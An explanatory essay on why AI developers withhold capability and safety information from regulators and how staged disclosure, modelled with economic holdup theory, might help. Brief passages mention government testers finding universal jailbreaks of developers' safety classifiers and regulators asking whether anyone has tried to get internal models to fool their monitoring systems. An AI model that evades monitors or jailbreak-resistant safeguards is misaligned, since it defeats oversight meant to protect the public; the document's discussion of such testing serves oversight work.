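# Staged disclosure of AI capabilities and safety investments to regulators

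## Why AI developers hold back information that regulators want

Staged disclosure means sharing information in steps, where the receiver can respond and the sharer can stop after each one. In AI regulation, the sharer is a company that develops advanced models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the receiver is a regulator or a government testing body. The company knows far more than any government about what its models can do and what it has done to make them safe. But it cannot take back what it tells a regulator, and the regulator may use the information to delay or restrict a model. Disclosing in stages lets the company see how the regulator responds before sharing more.

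Regulators want the information early because they face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave society exposed. Much of the expertise that would help is inside the companies, but their knowledge is limited too. Tests before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the world, according to CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international review of the evidence.

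### Capabilities and safety investments

Regulators want two kinds of information. The first is about capabilities, and includes the results of evaluations (tests of what a model can do), plans for training runs, and how a company uses its models internally. Internal use matters because developers now use their strongest models for AI research, sometimes well before the public can use them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about such models, including how a model scores on tests of automated research, how far its abilities diverge from those of the public models, and whether it typically runs for seconds or for days without human steering. In October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models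 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

The other kind of information concerns safety investments, which include the staff and computing that a developer devotes to safety, the safeguards it has built, and the results of testing them. Charnock and colleagues would ask which systems monitor an internal model, whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool those systems, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The US government has also begun to ask about safety investments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies at a White House meeting in December agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of that month.

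A regulator that knows only about a model's capabilities, or only about its safeguards, can make serious mistakes. The risk from a model that finds unknown software vulnerabilities depends greatly on whether outsiders have tried hard to break its safeguards or nobody has tested them. A cautious regulator that knows only about the capability will restrict the model too much. Nor can a regulator tell whether safeguards are strong enough without knowing what the model can do.

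### Why a tax on harm does not remove the need

Regulators may still need a developer's private information even if they charge it for the harm its model does to others. The charge is meant to make the developer use what it knows to make the right decision, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, shows why this can fail. The paper models one developer and N households over two periods. In the first, the developer releases its algorithm to everyone or, as a beta test, to a limited group. In the second, it releases the algorithm widely or withdraws it. Nobody knows beforehand how much harm the algorithm will do to bystanders, and the developer is more optimistic about this than the rest of society.

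If both sides held the same expectations, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurred would work perfectly. An optimistic developer, however, expects a small bill and releases too much. So the regulator might instead set the tax in advance, on the basis of its own expectations. For each user in the second period the right tax is then

N × Eₛ + χ × (Eₛ − E_d)

where Eₛ is the harm that the regulator expects one more user to cause each household, E_d is the developer's expectation of the same harm, and χ measures how far the developer suffers from it too (0 for not at all, 1 for as much as a household does). The first term charges for the expected harm to households. The second corrects for the developer's underestimate of its own share, so an optimist pays more. The tax in the first period needs a further correction, because the two sides also disagree about how valuable the test will prove.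 Both corrections depend on what the developer really expects, and only the developer knows that. Asked, it would feign pessimism to lower its bill. The best the regulator can do with an ordinary per-user tax is to fit the rate to an average developer, which generally gives the wrong amount of testing.

Limiting the number of test users, then approving or withdrawing the algorithm according to the results, does work in the model, and the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's expectations. But this result depends on two assumptions. First, the 2026 version of the study takes the algorithm as given. In the 2023 working paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, an earlier version of the same study, the developer also chose how innovative an algorithm to build, and testing with approval no longer guaranteed an efficient outcome. Second, and more important for disclosure, everyone in the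 model sees the test results. Guerreiro and colleagues state that their central problem is uncertainty that both sides share, and that extracting hidden information from a developer is a different problem. Real developers run many of their tests in-house, so a regulator that relies on those results knows only what the developer chooses to share.

### Reasons for silence and reasons to share

The most direct reason developers withhold information is that the regulator may respond by restricting or delaying the model. In June 2026, for example, a government order suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Less serious disclosures carry a milder form of this risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may attract the regulator's scrutiny by reporting highly autonomous internal models or little human oversight of them.

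Disclosure can also raise the standard a developer has to meet next time, which economists call the ratchet effect. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying the model widely inside the company. A regulator could respond by requiring at least 24 hours of testing for every later model, or by deciding that the company could spare a week.

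Developers also hold back information that could help their rivals. Competitors who learn of a large training run months before any release can see where a company is heading, and a visible shift of computing towards internal research may push them to speed up their own. A promise of confidentiality helps only as far as the developer trusts everyone who may eventually see the information, and that group can change. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has changed its name, and in November 2026 *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, described a request that its officials report informally to a White House office.

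A fourth reason is fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger is useful to anyone who later sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that parties hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the same worry. A developer that reveals a risk before it has a remedy may have no protection from the legal consequences, so they suggested safe harbours, rules that shield a party from penalty if it meets stated conditions such as reporting promptly.

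Finally, developers fear bad press, since a failed stress test can easily make headlines. This fear can keep information from regulators even before there is anything to disclose. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in which case the information is never gathered.

But sharing information also helps developers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Government testers found ways round them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many requests), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Without this testing, they might have learned of the weaknesses from an attacker.

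Reputation can also be a reason to disclose. When a developer publishes its practices, others can check its later claims against them, and a rival that publishes nothing may look worse by comparison. Disclosure also gives a developer some influence over the rules. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that when the leaders of the two companies called for tighter controls on 30 November 2026, they pointed to their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. It is hard for a company to cite such a pause without disclosing something about what prompted it.

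Some disclosure is compulsory, but developers still have considerable freedom over its timing, detail and candour. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in legally required reports, because a written record could embarrass them later. They also concede that outsiders can hardly verify such a report without access to the internal models. The written record seems more likely to deter false statements than to deter reports that lack detail.

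Some of these reasons for silence need different remedies. Confidential channels reasonably address concerns about rivals and the press, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends letting governments keep reports of adverse events confidential for this purpose. A safe harbour addresses concerns about liability. Neither remedy addresses the fear of restriction or tougher requirements, because developers who have that fear are worried about the regulator itself. Charnock and colleagues note, in discussing weak safeguards, that sharing information privately cannot stop a regulator from finding a developer's practices inadequate.

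### Holdup

The remaining difficulty is what economists call holdup, in which one party makes a move it cannot undo and the other then takes the benefit without giving the expected return. The first party foresees this and does too little, or nothing. The standard example is a supplier who builds a factory to serve a single customer and then has to accept whatever price the customer offers. In disclosure, a developer cannot take back what it tells the regulator. The return it expects might be a prompt answer, a settled requirement, help with testing or protection from penalties.

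A simple game illustrates why a developer might withhold information from a regulator. The payoffs are invented, and only their order affects the result. The developer moves first and either withholds its information or shares it. If it shares, the regulator either sets conditions in proportion to the risk or imposes a restriction that goes well beyond what the information warrants.

| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
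|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | No move | 0 | 0 |
| Shares | Measured response | 3 | 4 |
| Shares | Restriction | −5 | 5 |

The regulator moves last. Once it has the information, it restricts, because restriction gives it 5 and a measured response gives it 4. It need not be acting in bad faith. The public may blame a regulator for a harm it failed to prevent and hardly notice a useful product that arrived a year late, which alone could account for the extra point. The developer expects to be restricted, which would give it −5, so it says nothing and gets 0. The regulator also gets 0, though a measured response would have given the developer 3 and the regulator 4.

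A regulator's promise to respond with restraint is not enough by itself to persuade the developer to share. Once the developer has shared, the regulator still gains one point by breaking its promise, and the developer knows this. Sharing gains the developer 3 points if the regulator shows restraint and loses it 5 if the regulator restricts it, so the developer would share only if it thought the chance of restraint was above five in eight. But because the regulator gains only one point by restricting, anything that lowered its payoff from restriction by more than that would lead it to choose restraint and the developer to share. A binding commitment could do this, as could the loss of future disclosures in a repeated exchange.

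### When restriction is the right answer

All of this assumes that a measured response is better overall than restriction, which may often not be true. Suppose the developer's evaluations show that its model gives a novice working help with a biological weapon, and that its safeguards fail under modest pressure. Letting the release go ahead might then be worth −10 to the regulator and be far worse for the public. Restriction is the correct response to that disclosure, not a hold-up, even though the developer loses and may still wish it had kept quiet. Making such restrictions possible is much of the reason for wanting disclosure.

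One way to distinguish a legitimate withdrawal from holdup is to ask what rule the developer and the regulator would have accepted before either knew the test results. The second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' scheme is such a rule. The regulator approves the algorithm if its value to a user is at least as great as the harm that one more user is expected to cause everyone, and otherwise withdraws it. A regulator that withdraws a model that fails this test is applying the rule as intended, but it engages in holdup if it withdraws a model that passes because it now has the power to do so and fears bad publicity.

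In practice, holdup will be hard to distinguish from justified restriction, for the same reason that the taxes failed. A developer that expects little harm will regard a restriction as holdup even when the regulator sincerely thinks the evidence demands it. Outsiders will also find it hard to interpret a developer's silence, because a developer that fears unfair treatment behaves like one with a dangerous model. Regulators therefore shouldn't encourage disclosure by promising never to restrict. It is more useful for them to promise that they will impose restrictions only in response to findings they have specified in advance.

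Staged disclosure is meant to limit what the developer risks at each step and to give the regulator a reason not to overreact. The developer might begin with a summary of its evaluation results and wait. If the regulator responds promptly and sensibly, the developer shares the details of its safeguards, and later the tests that those safeguards failed. If the regulator overreacts, the developer stops, having exposed only the summary, and the regulator does not get the rest. Each response also shows the developer what kind of regulator it is dealing with. Staged disclosure works only if a small disclosure gives the regulator correspondingly small grounds for restrictions, which is far from guaranteed. One alarming score in the first summary may be enough to stop a release, and a regulator with broad powers can suspend a model on very little information.

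## Investing in instalments: an answer to holdup

Often no contract can make a regulator respond well to each step of a disclosure. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) shows when the prospect of further steps is enough to make the regulator do so. The model is of a seller and a buyer, but much of the reasoning also applies to a developer and a regulator, and the conditions are exact enough to show where it doesn't.

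### The exchange, step by step

The seller can spend money on something that benefits only the buyer. If it spends k in total, the buyer receives a benefit u(k), which rises with k at a decreasing rate. The ideal investment maximizes the surplus, u(k) − k. Both sides can see what the seller has spent, but neither could prove it in court, so they cannot write a contract about it. The buyer enjoys the benefit whether or not it pays, so if the seller invested everything at once, the buyer would pay nothing. The seller therefore invests nothing, just as the developer in the one-shot game said nothing.

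Pitchford and Snyder divide the investment into instalments. In each round, the seller adds a little to its investment, and the buyer sees the addition and pays. The exchange then ends with probability θ, the breakdown probability, for reasons outside their control. Otherwise, they begin another round. When the exchange ends, the buyer keeps the benefit of everything the seller has built, and the seller keeps all the payments.

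Each side also stops cooperating for good if the other defaults, whether the buyer fails to pay or the seller fails to invest. This threat is credible because once each side expects the other to do nothing, neither gains by acting alone. For the same reason, the model also has a possible outcome in which the seller never invests. Pitchford and Snyder solve for the outcome with the largest expected surplus, so they show only that cooperation can sustain itself.

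### Why the steps must shrink

After each instalment the buyer has a choice. If it refuses to pay, it saves the price of that instalment and loses everything the seller would have done later. So it pays only if the instalment is no larger than the expected value of what is still to come:

k_t − k_(t−1) ≤ (expected surplus if the exchange goes on) − (surplus if it stops now)

where k_t is total investment after step t. As the total approaches its upper limit, less remains to be gained and the threat to stop loses force. The instalments have to shrink with it. The first can be the largest, because that is when the buyer has most to lose.

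In the best outcome, the buyer repays exactly the seller's costs, so the seller makes no profit. Any profit would come out of the buyer's future gains. The buyer would then have less to lose, and the instalments would have to be smaller.

To find the sequence, Pitchford and Snyder make every instalment as large as the buyer's constraint allows. The totals then follow the rule

u(k_t) = H(θ) + k_(t−1)/(1−θ)

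where H(θ) is the highest value that u(k) − k/(1−θ) can reach for any k. Starting from k_0 = 0, the rule gives k_1, which then gives k_2, and so on. H(θ) is also the expected surplus from the whole exchange. The risk of breakdown works like a surcharge on investment: a unit that costs 1 enters the formula as 1.11 when θ is 0.1, and as 1.67 when θ is 0.4. As θ falls towards zero the surcharge disappears and the expected surplus approaches the ideal. If θ is too high, the method may support nothing at all. Where the first unit of investment is worth twice its cost, for instance, Pitchford and Snyder's result holds only for θ below one half.

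Investment never quite reaches the ideal level in their model, and the same happens in others. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two players who can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. A cheated player cannot take back what it has given, so it can punish the other only by withholding promised increases. Near the ideal level, a further increase adds almost nothing to the joint gain, while a player who skips its own contribution still saves the full cost. Cooperation therefore rises in every period but never reaches the ideal level. In one of their examples, where the ideal level is 1 and the players value each period at 0.8 of the one before, cooperation starts at 0.4 and climbs towards 0.8. Lockwood and Thomas credit the basic insight, that irreversible moves have to be gradual, to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960.

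### A worked example

Pitchford and Snyder illustrate their result with u(k) = 2√k. The ideal investment is then 1, which gives a benefit of 2 and a surplus of 1. For this function H(θ) works out at 1 − θ. With θ = 0.1 the rule becomes

2√k_t = 0.9 + k_(t−1)/0.9

At the first step, k_0 is zero, so 2√k_1 = 0.9 and k_1 is about 0.20. At the second step, the right-hand side is 1.125, so k_2 is about 0.32. The columns for θ = 0.4 are a new calculation using the same rule and do not come from the paper.

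| | Total invested, θ = 0.1 | Size of step | Total invested, θ = 0.4 | Size of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Step 2 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Step 3 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Step 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Step 5 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 0.81 | | 0.36 | |
| Expected surplus | 0.90 | | 0.60 | |

When θ = 0.1, a buyer that refuses to pay at the first step gets a benefit of 0.90. If it pays 0.20 and continues, its expected payoff is also 0.90, so it is just willing to pay. If the seller had invested 0.5 straight away, the buyer would refuse, because refusing would be worth 1.41, more than the entire surplus of 1 that cooperation could produce. In this example, the buyer would refuse to pay after any first investment above 0.25, however small the risk of breakdown.

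With a one-in-ten chance of breakdown after each step, the exchange lasts ten steps on average and captures 90 per cent of the ideal surplus. Pitchford and Snyder calculate that most of this comes early, with a surplus of 0.70 if the exchange ends after one step and 0.91 if it lasts for five. With a four-in-ten chance of breakdown (θ = 0.4), the average exchange lasts two and a half steps, and a single step yields only 0.51. A less stable relationship produces less surplus because it tends to end sooner and because each instalment has to be smaller while it lasts.

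### Developers and regulators in the model

In AI regulation, the developer is the seller, and its investment is disclosure or safety work. The regulator is the buyer, and its payment is whatever it gives the developer in return. The breakdown probability is the chance that the arrangement ends because of something neither can prevent, such as a change of government, the departure of the officials who understood it, or a new law that replaces it.

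Pitchford and Snyder's model fits safety work better than it fits disclosure. A developer can add staff, computing or testing a little at a time, and more of each is generally useful to the public up to some point. The drawback of disclosure for a developer is mostly exposure, which depends on the content of the information rather than the amount. Pitchford and Snyder also assume that both sides know how valuable the remaining instalments would be. A regulator doesn't know what a developer has yet to tell it, so models in which the players exchange information need separate treatment.

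The order of the steps also differs, which is more surprising. A disclosure plan that runs from a summary to the failed tests grows more sensitive with each step, whereas in Pitchford and Snyder's model the largest step comes first. Their seller knows exactly what the buyer wants, so it learns nothing by starting small. A developer that isn't sure whether a regulator is reasonable has good reason to test it with something minor first. But if it saves what the regulator most wants to know for last, it will have nothing left to withhold after revealing it.

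Later instalments can safely be larger if the early ones leave the party making them some protection. In *Staged Financing*, Neher (1999) studied an investor who funds an entrepreneur's venture. Once the investor has paid, the entrepreneur can threaten to walk away unless the investor accepts a smaller claim. Funding the venture in rounds helps because the early rounds create assets that serve as the investor's collateral in later ones. Pitchford and Snyder describe the best plan in Neher's model as a finite series of instalments that eventually increase, whereas in their own model, which has no collateral, the seller's position tends to get worse. The closest equivalent to collateral in regulation would be a written finding or published rule that the regulator could not reverse without some harm to itself. If early disclosures produce these, a developer can reasonably leave its most sensitive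 information until later.

The breakdown probability θ applies to each step, not each year, so the two sides can lower it by moving faster. Suppose that in any year there is a 40 per cent chance that politics or staff changes will end the arrangement. With one step a year, θ is 0.4 and the expected surplus in the example is 0.60. With quarterly steps, θ falls to 0.12 and the surplus rises to 0.88. With monthly steps, the surplus is 0.96. Matthews (2008), in *Achievable Outcomes in Smooth Dynamic Contribution Games*, makes the same point about a wider class of models, in which the players have to move gradually but lose almost no time if the periods are short enough. A regulator that takes three months to answer each disclosure therefore makes it more likely that the officials who made the promise will leave before they can keep it.

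The harsh rule carries over less well. In the model, more investment is always welcome up to the ideal level, and everyone can see whether the buyer has paid. But a regulator may give nothing in return for a disclosure because it revealed a real danger, and a developer that then permanently stopped disclosing would be punishing the regulator for doing its job. The two may also disagree in good faith about whether a response was fair, and a permanent halt makes any such misunderstanding very damaging. Where the law requires reports, the developer can only make them less detailed, and even that threat may be hard to carry out if it will soon need the regulator's approval for another model.

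### Release day

Pitchford and Snyder's exchange has no known last step, and it would fail if it had one. Once the seller had made a final instalment, the buyer would lose nothing by refusing to pay, so the seller wouldn't make it. The same reasoning would then rule out the instalment before it, and so on back to the first. A model's release date looks very much like a known last step. By then the developer has handed over most of what the regulator wanted to know before release, and what it still holds back is worth less because officials can test the public version themselves.

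The problem is less severe if the developer will soon have another model to release. A regulator that cheats at the end of one review then loses early information about the next, and each new model brings new things to disclose, so the steps needn't shrink toward nothing. Lockwood and Thomas describe a comparable game, studied by Salant and Woroch in 1992, in which a regulator can cap a firm's prices and the firm makes irreversible investments that wear out. The firm's investment approaches the efficient level without ever reaching it. For AI developers, this remedy depends on both sides expecting the relationship to outlast the current model, which a small company with one important product may not expect.

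A bonus for finishing can also support a series of instalments with a known end. Pitchford and Snyder's model is what economists call a contribution game, in which players add to a shared project over time and cannot withdraw what they have put in. Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, found that players can essentially complete a project if they have enough rounds, similar preferences and enough patience. When the number of rounds is limited, their result requires a jump in the players' payoff at completion. Once the project is nearly done, each player would rather make the last contribution than lose the bonus, which makes the earlier contributions worthwhile.

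A developer has such a bonus because release brings revenue. The regulator needs one too, because it makes the last move. Public credit for completing a review on time might work, if officials valued it more than the safety of saying no.

People also cooperate for longer than this reasoning back from the end would suggest. Pitchford and Snyder cite experiments on the centipede game, including a 1992 study by McKelvey and Palfrey. Players take turns choosing whether to take the money and end the game or let the total grow. Perfectly calculating players would take the money at the first opportunity, but the people in the experiments let the game run for several rounds. Pitchford and Snyder add that a little goodwill may be enough to make a finite exchange work, for example if the seller is willing to hammer in the last nail for free.

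Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) found that players in contribution games gave more when there were several rounds than when there was one. The increase did not seem to depend on a bonus for completing the project, or on whether players could respond to what others in their group had done. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, cooperation comes entirely from that ability to respond. The experiment therefore supports giving people several rounds, but not the theory that they cooperate because of the threat to stop. A regulator that has lawyers and answers to the public may also be less forgiving than a laboratory volunteer.

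*Split it up to Create Incentives* (Martin and Schlag, 2020) shows that a suitable series of separate contributions can solve holdup in a single transaction if the players ignore very small gains. The final instalment can then be so small that cheating on it isn't worth the trouble. For a developer, this would mean disclosing everything important first and ending with something trivial, such as a corrected figure.

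The regulator may also postpone the end of the process by adding requirements. In *Project Design with Limited Commitment and Teams*, Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2013) modelled a manager who sets the requirements a team's project must meet, but can commit to them only when the project is close to completion. As the work advances, she has an incentive to extend the project. A regulator that asks for another round of tests whenever a developer nears release would be doing much the same. This would make the end unpredictable, as the instalment model requires, but it would also give the developer good reason to disclose less at the start.

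### The cost and size of a step

Pitchford and Snyder assume that observing and paying for each instalment costs nothing, and they call this assumption crucial. If each step has a fixed cost, the remaining gains eventually become too small to cover it. Both sides can then foresee which step will be the last, and the exchange unravels backwards from there. In the example with θ = 0.1, suppose that each further step costs the two sides 0.02 to arrange. After the tenth step, the remaining gains total less than 0.02, so nobody would go on to an eleventh.

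Disclosure has considerable fixed costs. Lawyers have to review each document, someone at the regulator has to read it, and checking it against the model costs even more. Monthly steps make a breakdown between steps less likely than quarterly ones do, but they need three times as many reviews. Fixed costs are also a problem for Martin and Schlag's solution, because its last steps are the least valuable and may cost just as much to process.

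Standard forms and permanent testing access would help because the setup work would be done once at the start instead of at each step. Once government testers have a secure connection to a developer's systems, another test takes relatively little work. The two sides could also agree to stop before the steps were no longer worth taking, but they would then need another solution to the problem of the last step.

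The size of the instalments is a harder problem. Pitchford and Snyder accept that investment may be lumpy, meaning it comes in pieces too large to divide. In their example, a first piece of 0.3 would give a defaulting buyer a benefit of 1.10, more than cooperation could ever be worth, so the exchange would never begin. A developer can spread safety spending over many months, but it cannot usefully disclose a tenth of the finding that its model helps novices make a pathogen, because the summary alone gives the regulator most of the important information.

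A regulator can also do more harm than Pitchford and Snyder's buyer, who can deprive the seller of at most one instalment. A single disclosure may lead a regulator to stop a whole product, so staging disclosure limits the loss only if the regulator's powers are staged too. For instance, a rule might allow a preliminary score to trigger further testing but not a suspension. The danger is that this rule would block a suspension even when a preliminary score is alarming enough to justify one that same day, as might occasionally happen.

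### Returns that come whole, or that the regulator can take back

A regulator can give some returns in small amounts, for example by answering one question at a time or having its testers report each weakness as they find it. But permission to release a model comes all at once, and a half-settled requirement is of little use. If the regulator can give its return only at the end, dividing the disclosures does not help, because the regulator is tempted to default by everything the developer has handed over without a return. In the example with θ = 0.1, suppose the buyer pays only after every third step. By then the seller has invested 0.39, which is worth 1.25 to the buyer. This is again more than the buyer could gain by cooperating, so it would refuse to pay.

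Returns are worth less to a developer if the regulator can withdraw them later. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, the buyer cannot reclaim its payments. The testers' advice on closing a loophole cannot be withdrawn either, because the developer has already used it. But a regulator can reverse an approval, and a new official can reopen a requirement that an earlier one had settled. If the buyer in the example could reclaim its past payments, by the fifth step it would have paid 0.49 and would expect only about 0.04 more from continuing. It would therefore take everything back, and a seller who foresaw this would not start. The risk also grows with time, since past returns accumulate while the value of what remains shrinks. Developers should therefore value returns they can use at once more than promises about how the regulator will treat them later.

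A regulator can give a developer something worth more than the effort it takes to provide, whereas a buyer's payment costs the buyer exactly what the seller receives. A prompt answer, for example, might save a developer months of delay and take the regulator a few days of staff time. The regulator saves little by withholding such an answer, so each step can be larger. But this helps only if the regulator is tempted to default to save effort. If it fears blame for a harmful product, making the answer easier to give won't change its mind.

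### Changing what happens if the exchange fails

The arrangements so far rely mainly on the developer's threat to stop. Another approach is to ensure that the first mover does not contribute alone. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, modelled two partners who take turns paying towards a project and cannot recover what they have paid. Some worthwhile projects are never finished. In a variant called the subscription game, the partners only promise contributions and pay once the promises cover the full cost, and the outcome is efficient. Disclosure could work similarly if the developer left its test results with a third party, which would pass them on only after the regulator had bound itself to specified responses. But this requires a regulator that can bind itself, and the instalment model was designed to work without one.

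Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, found another reason to expect more investment than the one-shot model predicts. In their model, the two parties can keep investing until they agree on terms. If they are patient enough, holdup need not lead to too little investment, even though they share the gains. Their later paper, *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question* (2019), explains why. If an investor does too little today, its partner expects it to make up the difference tomorrow. The partner therefore offers worse terms today, because settling now spares the investor that later cost. The prospect of a worse deal gives the investor more reason to invest at the start. The main remaining danger is that one party would do better by not dealing with the other at all.

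The 2019 paper concludes from this, counterintuitively, that a contract can encourage investment by making failure to agree more painful, when negotiations are unlikely to break down for outside reasons. The effect depends on the total loss from failure, whichever party bears it. Applied to AI, this would favour a law under which a stalled review hurt both the developer and the regulator, for example by delaying the release and requiring officials to explain the delay in public. Such a law would be a poor choice where θ is high, because if an election ended the talks, both sides would be penalised for a failure that neither had caused.

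## Revealing information in parts

A buyer can inspect a half-built factory before paying for it, but inspecting information means acquiring it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a paradox, since buyers don't know what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Beforehand, they can at best guess its value from how useful similar information has been on average.

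A regulator has a slightly easier problem. Leppälä argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that a buyer can know beforehand whether information is relevant, and mainly doubts whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. Similarly, a regulator knows that it wants the results of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but it is less sure that the developer ran a good test and will report the results honestly.

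### Selling proof a little at a time

Arrow treated a piece of information as indivisible. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, instead study evidence that comes in parts. In their model, a firm is considering hiring an agent. The agent knows whether she is competent and can prove it, but once she has, the firm has no reason to pay for the proof. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that revealing the evidence gradually reduces this problem, and that it can be best to give some away first and sell the rest in small pieces. Even then, the agent gets only part of what her information is worth, unless a third party helps.

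An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the firm gains 1 by hiring a competent agent, loses 1 by hiring an incompetent one, and thinks both are equally likely. Hiring without knowing which type the agent is is worth 0 on average, and hiring only if the agent is competent is worth 0.5. The firm pays before each test because it would refuse to pay afterwards. If it doesn't pay, the agent offers no more tests. A competent agent passes every test, and an incompetent one takes the tests too, because refusing would reveal that she is incompetent.

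If a single test reveals which kind of agent the firm has, the firm will pay up to 0.5 for it. Both kinds of agent then receive 0.5, because the firm pays before it sees the result.

The agent could first take an easier test, which an incompetent agent passes half the time. Three agents in four pass it, and two thirds of those who pass are competent. Hiring someone who has passed is therefore worth 1/3, and the test is worth three quarters of that, or 1/4. After a pass, the decisive test is worth another 1/3, because it removes a one-in-three chance of losing 1. A competent agent collects 1/4 + 1/3, or 0.58. An incompetent agent always collects the first payment but collects the second only half the time, for an average of 0.42.

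| Tests | Competent agent receives | Incompetent agent receives | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Ten, evenly spaced | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Limit with very many | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The firm pays the same on average however many tests there are. Dividing the proof into more tests moves money from incompetent agents to competent ones, because only agents who have passed every test so far receive the later payments. A competent agent is worth 1 to the firm, but with tests of this kind she never gets more than 0.69.

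A competent agent can gain by giving some information away if the firm starts out more doubtful. Suppose the firm thinks only one agent in five is competent. A single decisive test is then worth just 0.2. A competent agent does better to begin with a free test that an incompetent one passes a quarter of the time. After she passes, the firm thinks she is as likely to be competent as not, and she can sell it the decisive test for 0.5. The firm would have paid nothing for the first test, because hiring her after a pass would only break even. She loses nothing by giving it away, because she knows she will pass.

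A competent agent can do better still with a trusted third party. Suppose the firm again thinks the agent is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and deposits 1 with the third party, who tests the agent and gives her the full amount if she passes or returns it to the firm if she fails. The firm accepts because it expects to pay 0.5 for something worth 0.5. Without the third party, the firm would have to make any payment that depended on the result after learning it, and would then refuse to pay.

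For AI regulation, the division of returns between developers with weak safeguards and those with strong ones matters more than the total. A regulator that gives its whole return before seeing any evidence rewards both equally. Giving part of the return after each successful test makes good safety work more profitable. The example does not account for the risk that a sound model fails a badly designed test and its developer then loses every later return.

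### Why disagreement can make steps pay

*Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion about a seller and buyer who start with the same beliefs. In its model, neither side knows the truth. The seller offers a test at a stated price in each of a fixed number of periods, and if the buyer accepts, both see the result. The seller must honour the current offer but cannot commit to later ones. Spreading the tests over several periods earns the seller nothing extra if the two start with the same beliefs, but always earns more if their beliefs differ.

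In their example, a manager must decide whether to update a firewall. He gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. If he is 90 per cent sure that his firm's data are safe and acts on that belief, he has a 90 per cent chance of being right, so he will pay only 0.1 to learn the truth. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same holds if he is 90 per cent sure that the data are vulnerable. The seller thinks the data are equally likely to be safe or vulnerable.

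The seller can earn more by starting with a free test. The test always raises an alarm if the data are vulnerable. If they are safe, it raises one with probability 1/9 and otherwise shows that they are safe. After an alarm, the manager thinks the data are as likely to be vulnerable as safe, and will pay 0.5 for a decisive test. Before the free test, he puts the chance of an alarm at 1/5, so he expects to pay 0.1, as before. The seller puts the chance at 5/9, so she expects to receive 5/18, or about 0.28.

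More periods generally raise the seller's expected revenue, but only up to a limit. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez calculate this limit from a binding contract in which the amount owed depends on the truth and is never negative. In the firewall example, the manager would promise to pay 1 if the data proved vulnerable and nothing otherwise. He would expect to pay 0.1, while the seller would expect to receive 0.5, which is more than she could expect from any number of successive tests.

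Sometimes two periods are enough. In another example, there are three possible states, and the choice between two actions matters only in the first two. The seller and buyer agree that those two are equally likely, but the seller gives the third a probability of 1/5 and the buyer gives it 1/2. The seller first reveals, for free, whether the choice matters. If it does, the buyer will pay 1 to learn which action is right. The seller expects to earn 0.8 this way, compared with 0.5 from selling everything at once. Further steps add nothing because the two no longer disagree. A developer and a regulator might similarly agree about which of two remedies would suit a suspected weakness and disagree only about whether the weakness exists. Once they settled that, the developer would have no reason to disclose the rest in parts.

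### Private knowledge and different beliefs

Hörner and Skrzypacz also assume shared initial beliefs, yet gradual selling helps their competent agent. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez explain the difference by noting that her gain disappears when averaged over both kinds of agent, before she knows which kind she is. The hiring example has the same property, with an average payment of 0.5 in every row. A seller gains from selling in steps when she expects the results to go better for her than the buyer does. The competent agent expects this because she knows something the firm doesn't, while the firewall seller has no private information and expects it only because her beliefs differ from the buyer's.

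A developer often has both reasons. If it has already run its evaluations, it resembles the agent who knows her own competence. If it is about to run a new test with government testers and nobody can predict the result, the firewall model fits better, especially if the developer is as optimistic about harm as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. But Rivera Mora and Rodriguez assume that each side knows what the other believes, which is a strong assumption when the developer has a reason to misstate its expectations.

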